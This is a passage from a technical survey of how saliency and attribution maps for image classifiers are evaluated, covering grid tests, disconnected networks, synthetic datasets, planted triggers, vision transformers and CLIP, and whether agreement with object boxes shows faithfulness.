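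Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are close to random. They also checked that Focus depends on what the network has learned. For a VGG16 that distinguishes dogs from cats, Grad-CAM's average Focus was 0.94, compared with 0.49 when the network's weights were random.

A mosaic is an unusual input for a classifier trained on single photographs. Arias-Duart and colleagues argue that each quadrant is an unaltered image at its usual resolution, so only the borders are unfamiliar. This is a real advantage over blacking out pixels, but the mosaic as a whole is still unfamiliar because the network has to combine evidence from four unrelated scenes into one output.

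The more serious problem is that the classifier may use evidence from a neighbouring cell. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM's map for "peacock" scored only 0.494, partly because it marked the round patch on an iguana's jowl. The patch resembles the eye-shaped spots on a peacock's feathers, so the classifier may well have counted it as evidence for "peacock". In another mosaic of the same classes, where the iguana's patch was hardly visible, the score was 0.818. Arias-Duart and colleagues search for pairs of classes with low scores, which may reveal what the network confuses. But we can't use a score both to judge the map and to diagnose the network unless we already trust one of them. Arias-Duart and colleagues assume only that evidence for a class is more common in photographs of that class, and *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which builds on the mosaic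 test, makes the same assumption.

Choosing only confidently classified photographs does not solve this problem, because such a photograph can still contain strong evidence for another class. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of one dog breed a score of 15 for that breed, 10 for a similar breed and 0 for each of the other 998 classes. The softmax probability of the correct breed is 0.993, so the photograph passes even a strict confidence filter. In a grid, it can still raise the similar breed's score.

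### Networks with disconnected cells

Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), found such a case with two dogs of different species in opposite corners of a grid. The classifier recognised each photograph correctly on its own, but in the grid the second dog affected the class score of the first. A map that marks both dogs might be right. To rule this out, they changed the network in a test called DiFull, short for "fully disconnected":

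1. Pass each of the four photographs in a 2-by-2 grid through the convolutional layers separately.
2. Give each photograph its own copy of the final classification layers.
3. Explain the output of one copy, and compute the grid pointing score for its cell.

The other three photographs can't influence this output, so any attribution they receive is wrong. The bottom-right photograph is deliberately of the same class as the top-left one. A method that marks everything resembling the class will mark both, although only the top-left one affects the output.

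Grad-CAM assigns attribution to disconnected photographs because it gives each channel a single weight, averaged over all locations. If a channel responds to dogs, the weight it receives because of the top-left dog also highlights the dog at the bottom right. Score-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Ablation-CAM fail for the same reason. Layer-CAM avoids this error because it does not average over locations. RISE also assigns attribution to disconnected photographs, but because its random masks often reveal parts of them together with parts of the connected photograph.

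The gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients score almost perfectly because the derivative of an output with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. A speckled gradient map with no useful detail inside the cell passes as easily as a precise one. Rao and colleagues therefore describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient in the longer version of the study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), which extends the tests from two networks to seven.

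Layer-wise relevance propagation also did well on DiFull, but Rao and colleagues show that the result depends on how the network is implemented. They insert a layer with two extra units that each sum the activations from the disconnected photographs. One unit feeds into the output with a positive sign and the other with a negative sign, so they cancel and every prediction stays the same. But the propagation rule used in the test follows only positive contributions, so it now assigns nearly all the attribution to photographs that have no influence. Nobody would build a classifier this way, but the example shows that a good score on one network doesn't necessarily carry over to an equivalent one.

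Grad-CAM's failure in DiFull is more relevant to some ordinary classifiers than to others. In an unaltered ResNet, a global pooling layer averages the last feature map before classification, so the gradient at that layer is the same at every location and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. Grad-CAM fails in DiFull because the altered network treats locations differently. The failure is more relevant to VGG19, whose final layers can weight locations differently even without the alteration. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is artificial and offer DiPart as a more natural version. DiPart keeps the separate outputs but passes the whole grid through the convolutional layers, so each output can also depend on a small area outside its own cell. The results are very similar, which addresses the concern about cut connections inside the convolutional layers, but DiPart still has a separate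 output for each cell, and this is what causes Grad-CAM's error on a ResNet. The error would matter in practice for a classifier that had learned to rely on one fixed part of the image, which Rao and colleagues give as a use case.

### The same layer and a little blur

Grad-CAM usually explains only the layers after the last convolution, while integrated gradients explain the whole network down to the pixels. Grad-CAM's task is therefore much easier, and the activations it starts from already represent large, recognisable features. Rao and colleagues removed this advantage by applying every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

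On the ordinary grid pointing game, integrated gradients and input × gradient (each value multiplied by its gradient) localise about as well as Grad-CAM when all three are applied at the last layer. Grad-CAM localises very poorly at the input, and on the seven networks of the longer study it does well only in layers near the end of the network. Much of the gap between these methods in the Focus table may therefore be due to the layer each one explains.

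Layer-wise relevance propagation scored well at all depths when $\gamma$, the parameter that controls how much extra weight positive contributions get, was above 0.01. At or below that value, scores were low, particularly at the input. Rao and colleagues suggest that if only positive contributions count, the signs assigned near the output stay the same all the way to the pixels. The input map then localises well because the last layer does, but it leaves out the negative contributions that the network computed in between.

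They also tried blurring the maps. Blurring helps because the score ignores negative values, even when they help identify the right cell. Averaging nearby pixels lets the negative values offset positive ones before the map is scored. Suppose each cell has two pixels, and integrated gradients give +1.2 and −0.8 in the right cell and +1 and −1 in a wrong cell. Counting only positive values, the right cell gets 1.2 out of 2.2, a score of 0.55. If we first average the two pixels in each cell, the right cell has 0.2 per pixel and the wrong cell has 0, so the score is 1.

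On VGG19, integrated gradients maps computed at the input and blurred with a kernel 257 pixels wide scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The blurred maps also tended to score high or low on the same grids as Grad-CAM's. The table gives the rank correlation between the localisation scores of Grad-CAM at the last layer and those of each method at the input, for different kernel widths.

| Method and network | No blur | 33 pixels | 65 pixels | 129 pixels | 257 pixels |
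|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Input × gradient, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Input × gradient, ResNet-152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

This makes the earlier conclusion that integrated gradients are nearly random seem too harsh. But the blurring also removes detail. Each cell is 224 pixels wide, so the largest kernel is wider than a whole photograph, and a map blurred this much can show which photograph matters but little about which part of it does. The blurring also spreads some attribution across the borders, which slightly lowers the DiFull score.

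Blurring input × gradient did not help on ResNet-152. Rao and colleagues blame batch normalisation, a step that centres the values inside the network around zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. When they added batch normalisation to VGG19, blurring stopped helping there too, which is good evidence for their explanation.

Tests that use grids and disconnected networks can't show whether a map marks the right part of the right photograph. To test this, researchers have to know what the network learned, and the most direct way to know that is to control its training data.

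### Pasted objects and rendered scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects from COCO into photographs of scenes. Their dataset, BAM, has ten object classes, ten scene classes and 1,000 images of every combination, such as a dog in a bamboo forest. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene. Because every object appears equally often in every scene, the object does not help the scene network classify the scene.

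They verified this by removing one part of the image at a time. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the same as guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. The relevant region for each network is therefore fairly certain, though only in relative terms. The scene network may still use the dog somewhat, but the dog matters less than the patch of forest it covers.

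Their scores compare two maps instead of comparing one map with a mask. If $G_{\text{obj}}(f)$ is the average attribution on the pasted object for network $f$, after rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1, the model contrast score is

$$\text{MCS} = G_{\text{obj}}(f_{\text{object}}) - G_{\text{obj}}(f_{\text{scene}})$$

An edge detector scores 0, even if it outlines the dog accurately, because it gives the same map for both networks. The input dependence rate uses only the scene network and is the percentage of images in which the pasted object gets less attribution than the same region without the object. Random regions score about 50%.

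Grad-CAM had the highest contrast among the methods that produce pixel maps, while guided backpropagation highlighted the dog's edges almost regardless of what the network had learned. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on input dependence, but the gradient had low contrast, so the ranking depends on the score used even within one benchmark.

Yang and Kim also varied how informative the dog was. When only bamboo forests contained a dog during training, removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten scene classes had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's effect on accuracy, while most other methods' attributions changed far less.

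For a third test, Yang and Kim searched for a dog-like patch that leaves all the network's class scores nearly unchanged, and checked whether the attribution in that region changed by more than 10%. It changed by more than that in over 80% of images for every method except Grad-CAM and the gradient. They count these changes as false alarms, which is debatable because a patch can leave the output unchanged when its positive and negative effects cancel, and they kept only the positive attributions. With the negative values removed, a faithful signed map with +3 on the dog's head and −3 on its body would look like an error.

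Yang and Kim concede that there is "no guarantee" that such results apply to natural photographs. They argue, however, that BAM is an easier test, and that a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones. This is plausible for guided backpropagation, whose maps barely respond to the task. But an artificial test isn't necessarily easier for every method, as Grad-CAM's trouble with DiFull shows.

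CLEVR-XAI, the dataset behind the relevance mass and rank scores, pairs rendered scenes of simple shapes with written questions and uses no pasted objects. The small cube is the relevant object for a question like "What colour is the small cube?" Another question about the same scene can have a different answer and relevant object, so a method can't score well on both by marking everything that stands out. Arras and colleagues compared ten methods of explaining a network that answers these questions, and some results contradicted earlier comparative studies.

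Arras and colleagues call the testbed "selective", "controlled" and "realistic". "Realistic" is harder to accept than the other two, since the scenes are much tidier than photographs. Even here, the question determines which object a sensible network should use, but the trained network may have used something else, such as the cube's colour reflected in a shiny neighbour.

### Rules that involve several objects

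In all these tests, one region is supposed to decide the classifier's answer. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) asked what happens when the classifier combines several regions. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses 64-by-64-pixel black images with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a 10-by-10-pixel box and a 4-by-4-pixel box. The researchers label the images by a rule, train a network on them and use new images to check that it has learned the rule.

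Two of the seven rules use a single object. In one, the label is 1 if the large box is present, and in the other, the label depends only on the letter. The remaining five combine objects. One gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present. In another, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and otherwise on the letter. A classifier of baseball bats might similarly rely on the glove when the image contains a player, and on the bat itself when it does not.

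Kim and colleagues score each map by the share of its attribution that falls on relevant objects and the share that falls on irrelevant ones. They count a map as successful if more than half of its attribution falls on relevant objects.

With the simple rules, most methods passed on average, including integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM. The gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Even the methods that passed shifted some attribution to irrelevant objects whenever they were visible, although the rule had not changed.

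Every method did worse with the complex rules. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT (which compares activations with those for a reference image) only narrowly reached 0.5 on average, and Grad-CAM fell further. Only one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation passed for every combination of objects under a complex rule, and it did so only with the two-box rule. For most pairings of method and complex rule, irrelevant objects received more attribution than relevant ones in over half of the object combinations tested.

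Under one of the rules, the label depends on the boxes if the large box is present and on the letter otherwise. Most methods succeeded when only the small box accompanied the letter, and all failed when the large box was present. This may be because the maps favoured the letter whether or not it mattered. Maps from integrated gradients do look much alike across rules, with nearly every visible object highlighted, so a user could not work out the rule from them.

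The check on the networks shows that the predicted label follows the rule, but an irrelevant letter might still change the class score slightly without changing the label. A map that marked the letter would then be less wrong than its evaluation score suggests.

The black background also favours some methods. Input × gradient assigns zero to every black pixel because it multiplies by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients does the same if the baseline is black. The four methods that failed the simple rules don't multiply by the pixel's value. This probably explains part of why they did worse, and it is a good reason to doubt that the ranking holds for ordinary photographs.

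Kim and colleagues also tested a more natural background by placing the same letter and boxes on photographs of baseball stadiums. In the worst combination of objects, every method scored far below 0.5 even for the simple rules, and the complex rules were again harder. Scores also dropped from simple to complex rules with AlexNet, VGG16 and networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the image. They conclude that SMERF gives a rough "optimistic upper bound" on performance in real applications. The evidence supports this for the methods' general level, though a stadium photograph with a white box added is still very different from a photograph where the experimenter hasn't determined which features the network uses.

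### Planted triggers

A test with a planted trigger can use ordinary photographs and a classifier that retains most of what it has learned. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an ImageNet classifier for two more passes over data they had altered. For each trigger, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley face, into one image in every 3,000 and changed the label. The network then classified 95.8% of new images with the smiley face as "bullfrog", whatever else they showed. Its accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

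The pasted picture measures 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the image, and its position is random. Casper and colleagues blurred its edges so that the network could not simply learn to detect a sharp border. They then ran 16 attribution methods from the software library Captum on 100 images with triggers, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG19, and computed the Pearson correlation between each map $A$ and the trigger's mask $M$ (1 on the trigger, 0 elsewhere):

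$$\rho = \frac{\text{cov}(A, M)}{\sigma_A\, \sigma_M}$$

Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector that has no access to the network. The gradient, LIME (which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered images) and three other methods that alter the input were modestly better than the edge detector on average, but integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation were not.

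This is a poor result, because the network relies unusually strongly on the trigger and the test images contain it. But the result may be partly due to the way maps are scored. If positive and negative values of equal size alternate within the trigger and the map is zero elsewhere, the correlation is exactly 0, even though the map has located the trigger perfectly. Taking magnitudes would raise it to 1. Integrated gradients produce speckled maps with both signs, so this may have lowered their score, as it did on the grids before blurring. Correlation is also higher for maps that cover more of the trigger. A map that marks only a tenth of the trigger, such as the eyes of the smiley face, and nothing outside it scores about 0.30.

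The mask may also be incomplete. Two of the four pasted triggers each work on only one kind of image. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet "orangutan", but the network learned to ignore the star in other images. To follow this rule, the network must also recognise the wallet, so a faithful map could reasonably mark the wallet too.

Casper and colleagues are cautious about occlusion's success. A compact square picture suits a method that slides a patch across the image, and they note that occlusion works poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features. They defend planted triggers because finding one is close to the practical task of finding an unknown fault, with the advantage that the right answer is known. But they write that a planted association may be much easier to find than a real fault, and that it is unclear how strongly failure on their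 benchmark counts against a tool.

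## 2021 to 2026: the scores applied to transformers and image–text models

Researchers designed most of these tests for convolutional networks, whose layers keep a grid of positions that correspond to places in the image. Since about 2021, they have increasingly had to explain vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and models that match images with text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Researchers can still compute the old scores for these models, but the maps are often coarser, and it is less clear what to compare them with.

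### Patches and captions

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a token, which is a vector of numbers. Many versions add a class token, which the network uses to make its prediction. In every layer, a step called self-attention lets each token take in information from all the others. ViT-B/16, a standard model, uses patches 16 pixels wide, so a 224-by-224 image becomes 14 by 14 patches. ViT-B/32 uses patches 32 pixels wide, so the same image becomes 7 by 7. An average box in the test of Schulz and colleagues would cover about 33 patches in ViT-B/16 and eight in ViT-B/32.

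Gradient methods can still give a value for every pixel, but many methods made for transformers give one value per patch and enlarge the result. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, show how such maps spill over the edges of objects. Self-attention also mixes information between tokens, so by the middle of the network a token that started as a patch of sky can carry information about the bird beside it. A map that marks this token may correctly show where the network stores the evidence, but on the photograph it marks the sky. IBA had a milder version of this problem in VGG-16, but in a transformer each token can depend on the whole image.

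Image–text models also change what a map explains. OpenAI's CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained on 400 million image–text pairs to give matching images and texts similar vectors. The map explains the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector of whatever text the user supplies. An ImageNet label comes with boxes for one class, but a caption such as "a black dog beside a yellow hydrant" names two objects, two colours and a relation, so a box around the dog covers only part of what the caption describes.

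Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, divide a patch's attribution among the words. They compute maps for subsets of the words and give each word its Shapley value, which is the average change in the patch's attribution when that word is added, over all orders of adding the words. In an invented example, a patch has attribution 0 with no words, 0.3 with "dog", 0.1 with "black" and 0.6 with "black dog". Adding "dog" contributes 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is 0.4, and "black" gets 0.2. An ordinary map shows only the 0.6, so scoring it against the dog's box doesn't distinguish attribution due to "dog" from attribution due to "black".

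### Grad-CAM on a transformer

Grad-CAM needs channels laid out on a spatial grid, and a transformer has no single equivalent. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, started with more than 550 papers and found 175 that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Most of the 175 don't fully explain, in mathematics or in code, how they adapted the method.

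Anyone explaining a transformer has to choose a layer and then a place within it: the tokens before attention, the attention weights, the output of each attention head, or one of several later stages. They also have to decide what to do with the class token, whether to combine the attention heads, and how to arrange the remaining tokens in a grid. Wall and colleagues describe these options without calling any of them correct.

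The choice of where to take the features can determine whether there is a map at all. If the network predicts from the class token alone, nothing that happens to the patch tokens after the last layer's attention step can affect the output, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. The tokens just before that step do give a map, because the class token still attends to them. A widely used program, pytorch-grad-cam, takes its features from there.

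A row labelled "Grad-CAM" can therefore refer to different methods in different papers. Schinagl and colleagues find Grad-CAM the worst of the methods they tested on ViT-B/16 by both deletion and insertion, although it had often done well on convolutional networks. The poor result may apply to Grad-CAM on transformers generally or only to one adaptation of it, and a reader can't tell which without knowing the choices above.

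### Object masks and pixel accuracy

Chefer, Gur and Wolf, who developed a way to propagate relevance through attention layers, made a segmentation test common for transformers in 2021. The evaluator thresholds the relevance map, treats the remaining pixels as the predicted object, and compares them with an ImageNet object mask.

Schinagl and colleagues use the test to check AHA, a method they had trained on other scores. AHA is a second network that outputs a map for a given image and class, and it is trained to lower the classifier's deletion score and raise its insertion score. Both scores depend on sorting pixels, which gives no useful gradient, so Schinagl and colleagues use a soft version of sorting in which a region can belong partly to the top $k$. The table gives their segmentation results for ViT-B/32. ViT-CX and TIS measure the effect of masking tokens, while MDA also uses deletion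 and insertion, to search for the best order of patches in each image.

| Method | Mean average precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.678 | 0.535 | 0.428 |
| TIS | 0.705 | 0.586 | 0.460 |
| MDA | 0.796 | 0.702 | 0.487 |
| AHA | 0.790 | 0.667 | 0.483 |

The two methods that optimise deletion and insertion also agree best with the masks. Schinagl and colleagues conclude that AHA's maps reflect object locations and aren't an artefact of the training objective. That seems right, but the maps' sharp outlines may not come from the classifier. AHA processes the image with DINOv3, a separate pretrained vision model, and its basic version produces the map without running the classifier again.

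In one of their experiments, they fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 after adding a white circle to every training image of sunglasses, and its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. AHA, which they had trained on the original classifier, still marked the usual features of the class. Its map moved to the circle only when they refined the map for a few steps using the new classifier's gradients. The unrefined map would presumably score better against a mask of the sunglasses, even though it missed the shortcut.

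Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, use a different set of ImageNet masks and average the results over 19 thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95 of the rescaled map. Their method, ERIG, follows the path from a black image to the real one, as integrated gradients do, and divides each change in the output among the pixels. If $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$, that pixel's share is

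$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

A large $\tau$ makes the shares nearly equal. An earlier method, IDGI, makes them proportional to $g_i^2$. These are the results for ViT-Base:

| Method | IoU | Pixel accuracy | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.054 | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.649 |
| IDGI | 0.007 | 0.696 | 0.692 | 0.494 |
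| SmoothGrad | 0.115 | 0.711 | 0.367 | 0.798 |
| ERIG | 0.120 | 0.705 | 0.693 | 0.490 |

Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that the thresholded map classifies correctly as object or background, is almost useless here. IDGI's maps hardly overlap with the objects, yet their accuracy is within one point of ERIG's. If an object fills 30% of the image, an empty map gets every background pixel right, for an accuracy of 0.7 and an IoU of 0. A map that covers the whole object and an equal area of background has the same accuracy but an IoU of 0.5. Myana and colleagues explain that pixel accuracy does not penalise false positives relative to the size of the object. The IDGI row shows that it hardly penalises missing the object either.

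ERIG has the highest IoU on all six networks in the ImageNet comparison, but I would not take this to mean that it is sixteen times better than IDGI at finding objects.

ERIG and IDGI have nearly the same insertion and deletion scores, which depend only on the order of the pixels. The two maps may therefore rank the pixels similarly and differ mainly in how their values are spread. If a few pixels have extreme values and the rest are close to zero, the map is almost empty at most of the 19 thresholds. Averaging over the thresholds also explains why ERIG's 0.120 is so far below AHA's 0.667, and the two figures are not comparable.

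### Pointing and mass for small targets

In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) keep the pointing game and the mass-in-box score. They tested only convolutional networks, but their argument about resolution also applies to patches. A target covering a share $\rho$ of the image occupies about $\rho N$ cells of a map with $N$ cells. After enlargement, the map peaks at the centre of a cell, so a target narrower than a cell can lie between two centres, where no method can hit it. A target two cells wide and two cells high always contains a centre, which suggests a minimum of about four cells, or about 8% of the image for a 7-by-7 patch map and 2% for a 14-by-14 one.

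Their method gives each channel a different weight at each location, whereas Grad-CAM uses a single average gradient per channel. To compute these weights, it arranges the gradients in a matrix with one row per location and one column per channel, then keeps the strongest patterns by singular value decomposition. A fused version combines a coarse layer with a finer one.

They tested it on 859 brain scans, with tumour masks covering 3.3% of the image on average, and on 1,401 PASCAL VOC photographs, with boxes covering 44%. "Lift" is the mass-in-box score divided by the target's share of the image, so a uniform map gets 1. The table gives results for the scans before the slash and for the photographs after it.

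| Method | Median lift | Pointing game (%) | IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion, fused | 2.31 / 1.71 | 43.3 / 94.7 | 15.4 / 26.1 |
| SVD-Fusion, one layer | 2.19 / 1.72 | 25.8 / 91.2 | 14.9 / 29.0 |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 / 1.63 | 25.4 / 91.4 | 14.4 / 34.8 |
| LayerCAM | 1.67 / 1.37 | 30.7 / 84.8 | 14.7 / 39.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 / 1.53 | 19.9 / 89.0 | 11.8 / 37.8 |

Fusion helps most on small objects, as the resolution argument predicts. Pituitary tumours occupy an average of 0.9 cells in the coarse layer, and fusion raises the hit rate on them from 7.3% to 27.7%. On the photographs, the fused version has the best pointing score in the table but the worst IoU. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the low IoU to the large boxes, which a diffuse map fills better than a compact one. Their method has the highest IoU on objects that cover less than a tenth of the image, which supports this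 explanation.

They also report deletion and insertion, because how well a map is localised may not reflect how faithful it is when the classifier uses context. Context may explain why the fused method's lift is 1.73 for gliomas but 4.20 for meningiomas, although the two tumours occupy similar numbers of cells. Gliomas have indistinct edges and are surrounded by swelling, which lies outside the mask but which the classifier may use. Altering the swollen tissue and measuring the effect on the class probability would test this.

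The removal scores are less favourable to the method. On the scans, the fused version has the best insertion score, 0.847, but its deletion score of 0.510 is worse than Grad-CAM's 0.465. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues discount the deletion result because scans with missing tissue look nothing like the training images. The objection is fair, but insertion also produces scans with missing tissue.

They also randomised the classifier's final layer. LayerCAM, which had the best pointing score of the rival methods on the scans, produced maps that still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals. Its hits therefore depend little on what that layer learned.

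### IBA with a caption instead of a class

*Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) adapts IBA to CLIP. Its search keeps the cosine similarity between the noisy image's vector and the caption's vector high, instead of the class probability as in the original, so it needs no class label. A separate search adds noise to the text and marks the important words. The rest of the procedure is close to that of Schulz et al. (2020).

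Wang and colleagues kept a box test for one dataset, chest X-rays with boxes that match written findings. Their method has an IoU of 22.6%, the plain gradient 21.6% and Grad-CAM 5.6%. They say these figures may be too low for two reasons. The maps aren't shaped like boxes, and the model may have learned only a rough link between the X-rays and the notes, in which case even a perfect map of the model would miss the boxes. They therefore rely more on how the similarity changes when they alter the input.

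One of these tests is a variant of remove-and-retrain. They replace the most important parts of the training images, fine-tune the model on the altered images, and measure how much its loss rises on intact ones. On the X-rays, the loss rises by 38.7% with their maps and 25.5% with gradient maps. Validating on intact images makes the methods easier to compare, because every method is tested on the same images. But the loss can also rise because the model has adapted to the altered images, so the score still doesn't separate the effect of missing information from the effect of unfamiliar input.

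Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object that this search is random, depends heavily on the weight $\beta$, and can't show evidence against the caption. In their example, a map for "dog" still highlights a cat's face. They multiply all the features $z$ of a layer by a single number $\lambda$, which runs from 0 to 1, and let the noise shrink to nothing. With $S$ for the cosine similarity, the attribution of location $i$ is

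$$A_i = \sum_c \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\lambda z)}{\partial (\lambda z_{ic})}\, z_{ic}\, d\lambda$$

This is the integrated gradients formula, applied to the features of a hidden layer with a baseline of zero. It removes the randomness and allows negative values. But without noise, the map loses what distinguished IBA, because it no longer measures information in bits and has no equivalent of the guarantee about regions with zero bits.

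Zhu and colleagues use only the average drop and increase in confidence. They report no box test, even though ImageNet, one of their three datasets, has boxes. They avoid retraining because it takes too much compute, and insertion and deletion because these need a confidence score for a specific task. The second reason is weak, since one could plot the cosine similarity as pixels disappear just as easily as a class probability.

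### Average drop and average increase

These two scores come from the 2018 paper on Grad-CAM++. The evaluator rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it, and runs the model again. If $o_i$ is the original output for image $i$ and $s_i$ the new one, Wang and colleagues define

$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max(0,\, o_i - s_i), \qquad \text{increase} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[o_i < s_i]$$

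A good map should have a low drop and a high increase. Schinagl and colleagues measure the drop as a percentage of the original output, so their figures are on a different scale.

On ImageNet images, the narrowing method has a drop of 0.90 and an increase of 53.1%, compared with 1.16 and 49.4% for the method of Wang and colleagues. RISE has a slightly better increase, at 54.0%. The choice of layer matters about as much as the choice of method. Zhu and colleagues recommend layer 9, which has an advantage in the text scores but a worse image drop than layers 3 and 6 on all three datasets.

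The drop score does not penalize a map for keeping too much of the image. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so its drop is zero, the best possible result. Its increase is also zero, the worst possible result. But if the map dims one unimportant pixel, the output will change slightly, and it may well rise about as often as it falls. The increase would then be near 50%, close to the best results above, because the score counts how often the output rises, regardless of the amount.

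Real maps can benefit from the same weakness. On ViT-B/16, Schinagl and colleagues find an average drop of 12.5% for ViT-CX and 48.7% for MDA, but MDA does better on insertion minus deletion, with 0.456 against 0.396. A map with high values over much of the image will usually have a small drop, regardless of how well it ranks the regions. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues leave out both scores, citing the 2024 Opti-CAM paper, which criticises them and proposes a replacement.

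### What remains of the 2017 and 2020 protocols

The deletion and preservation games are still used as objectives as well as tests. AHA's training is a version of both, and it needs much the same protection against artefacts as Fong and Vedaldi's masks did. Schinagl and colleagues rank regions instead of single pixels, vary the size and position of the grid at random, and penalise isolated peaks. Fong and Vedaldi used a coarse mask, random shifts of the image and a smoothness term for the same purposes in 2017.

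Schinagl and colleagues also remove regions in both orders, as Schulz and colleagues did. They report the area between the two curves, using the classifier's accuracy instead of the class probability. They average over black, grey and blurred replacements, which makes the result less dependent on any one way of deleting a region. On ViT-B/16, AHA scores 0.523 without refinement and 0.589 with three refinement steps, while TIS scores 0.549.

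Thresholded overlap and the pointing game remain common, though evaluators now often compare pixels with a mask instead of fitting a box. None of these method papers uses the 2017 smallest-box test or the rank-in-box score in its main comparison. Rank-in-box would have been useful for ERIG and IDGI. It ignores the spread of the values, so it could show whether ERIG ranks more of the object's pixels near the top.

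## 2021 to 2026: whether agreement with a box shows that an explanation is faithful

Papers that report a localisation score usually want it to show more than where a map is bright, and Wan and colleagues even count the pointing game as a measure of fidelity. Few papers spell out the reasoning behind this, but it must run roughly as follows:

1. The classifier recognises the object.
2. It therefore uses the object's pixels.
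3. A faithful map therefore marks the object.
4. The map that lies most squarely on the object is therefore the most faithful.

Some researchers measure faithfulness on its own instead of inferring it from agreement with a box. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), for example, tests faithfulness by masking patches in order of attribution and reports agreement with annotations separately.

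### Classifiers that use the surroundings

A classifier can name an object correctly without relying mainly on its pixels. In Waterbirds-100, a dataset designed to encourage this, the training images show every waterbird on water and every landbird on land, while the test images mix the two. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained a network on this dataset. The network labelled 68.7% of the test images correctly, but only 43.4% of the waterbirds on land. Guessing would have given 50%, so the background outweighed the bird in more than half of these images. A faithful map of them would have to mark the land, which would count as an error when the map was scored against a box around the bird.

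Medical images can have the same problem without anyone intending it. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of brain scans. Earlier work had shown that the type of tumour in these scans can be predicted without looking at the tumour, because the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice reveal the type. High accuracy on these scans is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned what tumours look like.

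The use of context also makes it harder to compare scores across networks. When Dabkowski and Gal fitted boxes to their masks, AlexNet had a considerably higher error than GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They suspect that AlexNet needs more of the surroundings to classify an image. If so, its masks correctly extended beyond the object, and the higher error reflects AlexNet's use of context rather than a flaw in the masks.

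### Objects of which one part is enough

Even a classifier that uses only the object may not need all of it. In *Ablation Path Saliency*, Sagemüller and Verdier gradually replace an image with a blurred copy and search for the best order of replacement. One version of the search keeps the class probability high for as long as possible, and another lowers it as quickly as possible. They expected the features that survive longest in the first search to disappear earliest in the second, but often they did not. When the evidence for a class is plentiful, any of several features is enough, so the choice of which one to keep until last is almost arbitrary.

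Several different maps can then be equally faithful, but IoU and rank-in-box penalise all of them for leaving out the rest of the object. A mask that preserves the prediction can even fail the pointing game. In one of Sagemüller and Verdier's examples, strong smoothing pushed the mask into a corner of the photograph. The mask still contained enough of a dog's head for the network to recognise the dog, but its highest value was in front of the nose.

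### Maps that find objects whatever the network learned

The inference also assumes that more attribution on the object is always better. Suppose 70% of a network's evidence for "waterbird" comes from the bird and 30% from the water. A map that divides its attribution in the same proportions scores 0.7. Maps that score higher are less faithful because they understate the water's contribution, and a map that ignores the water scores 1.

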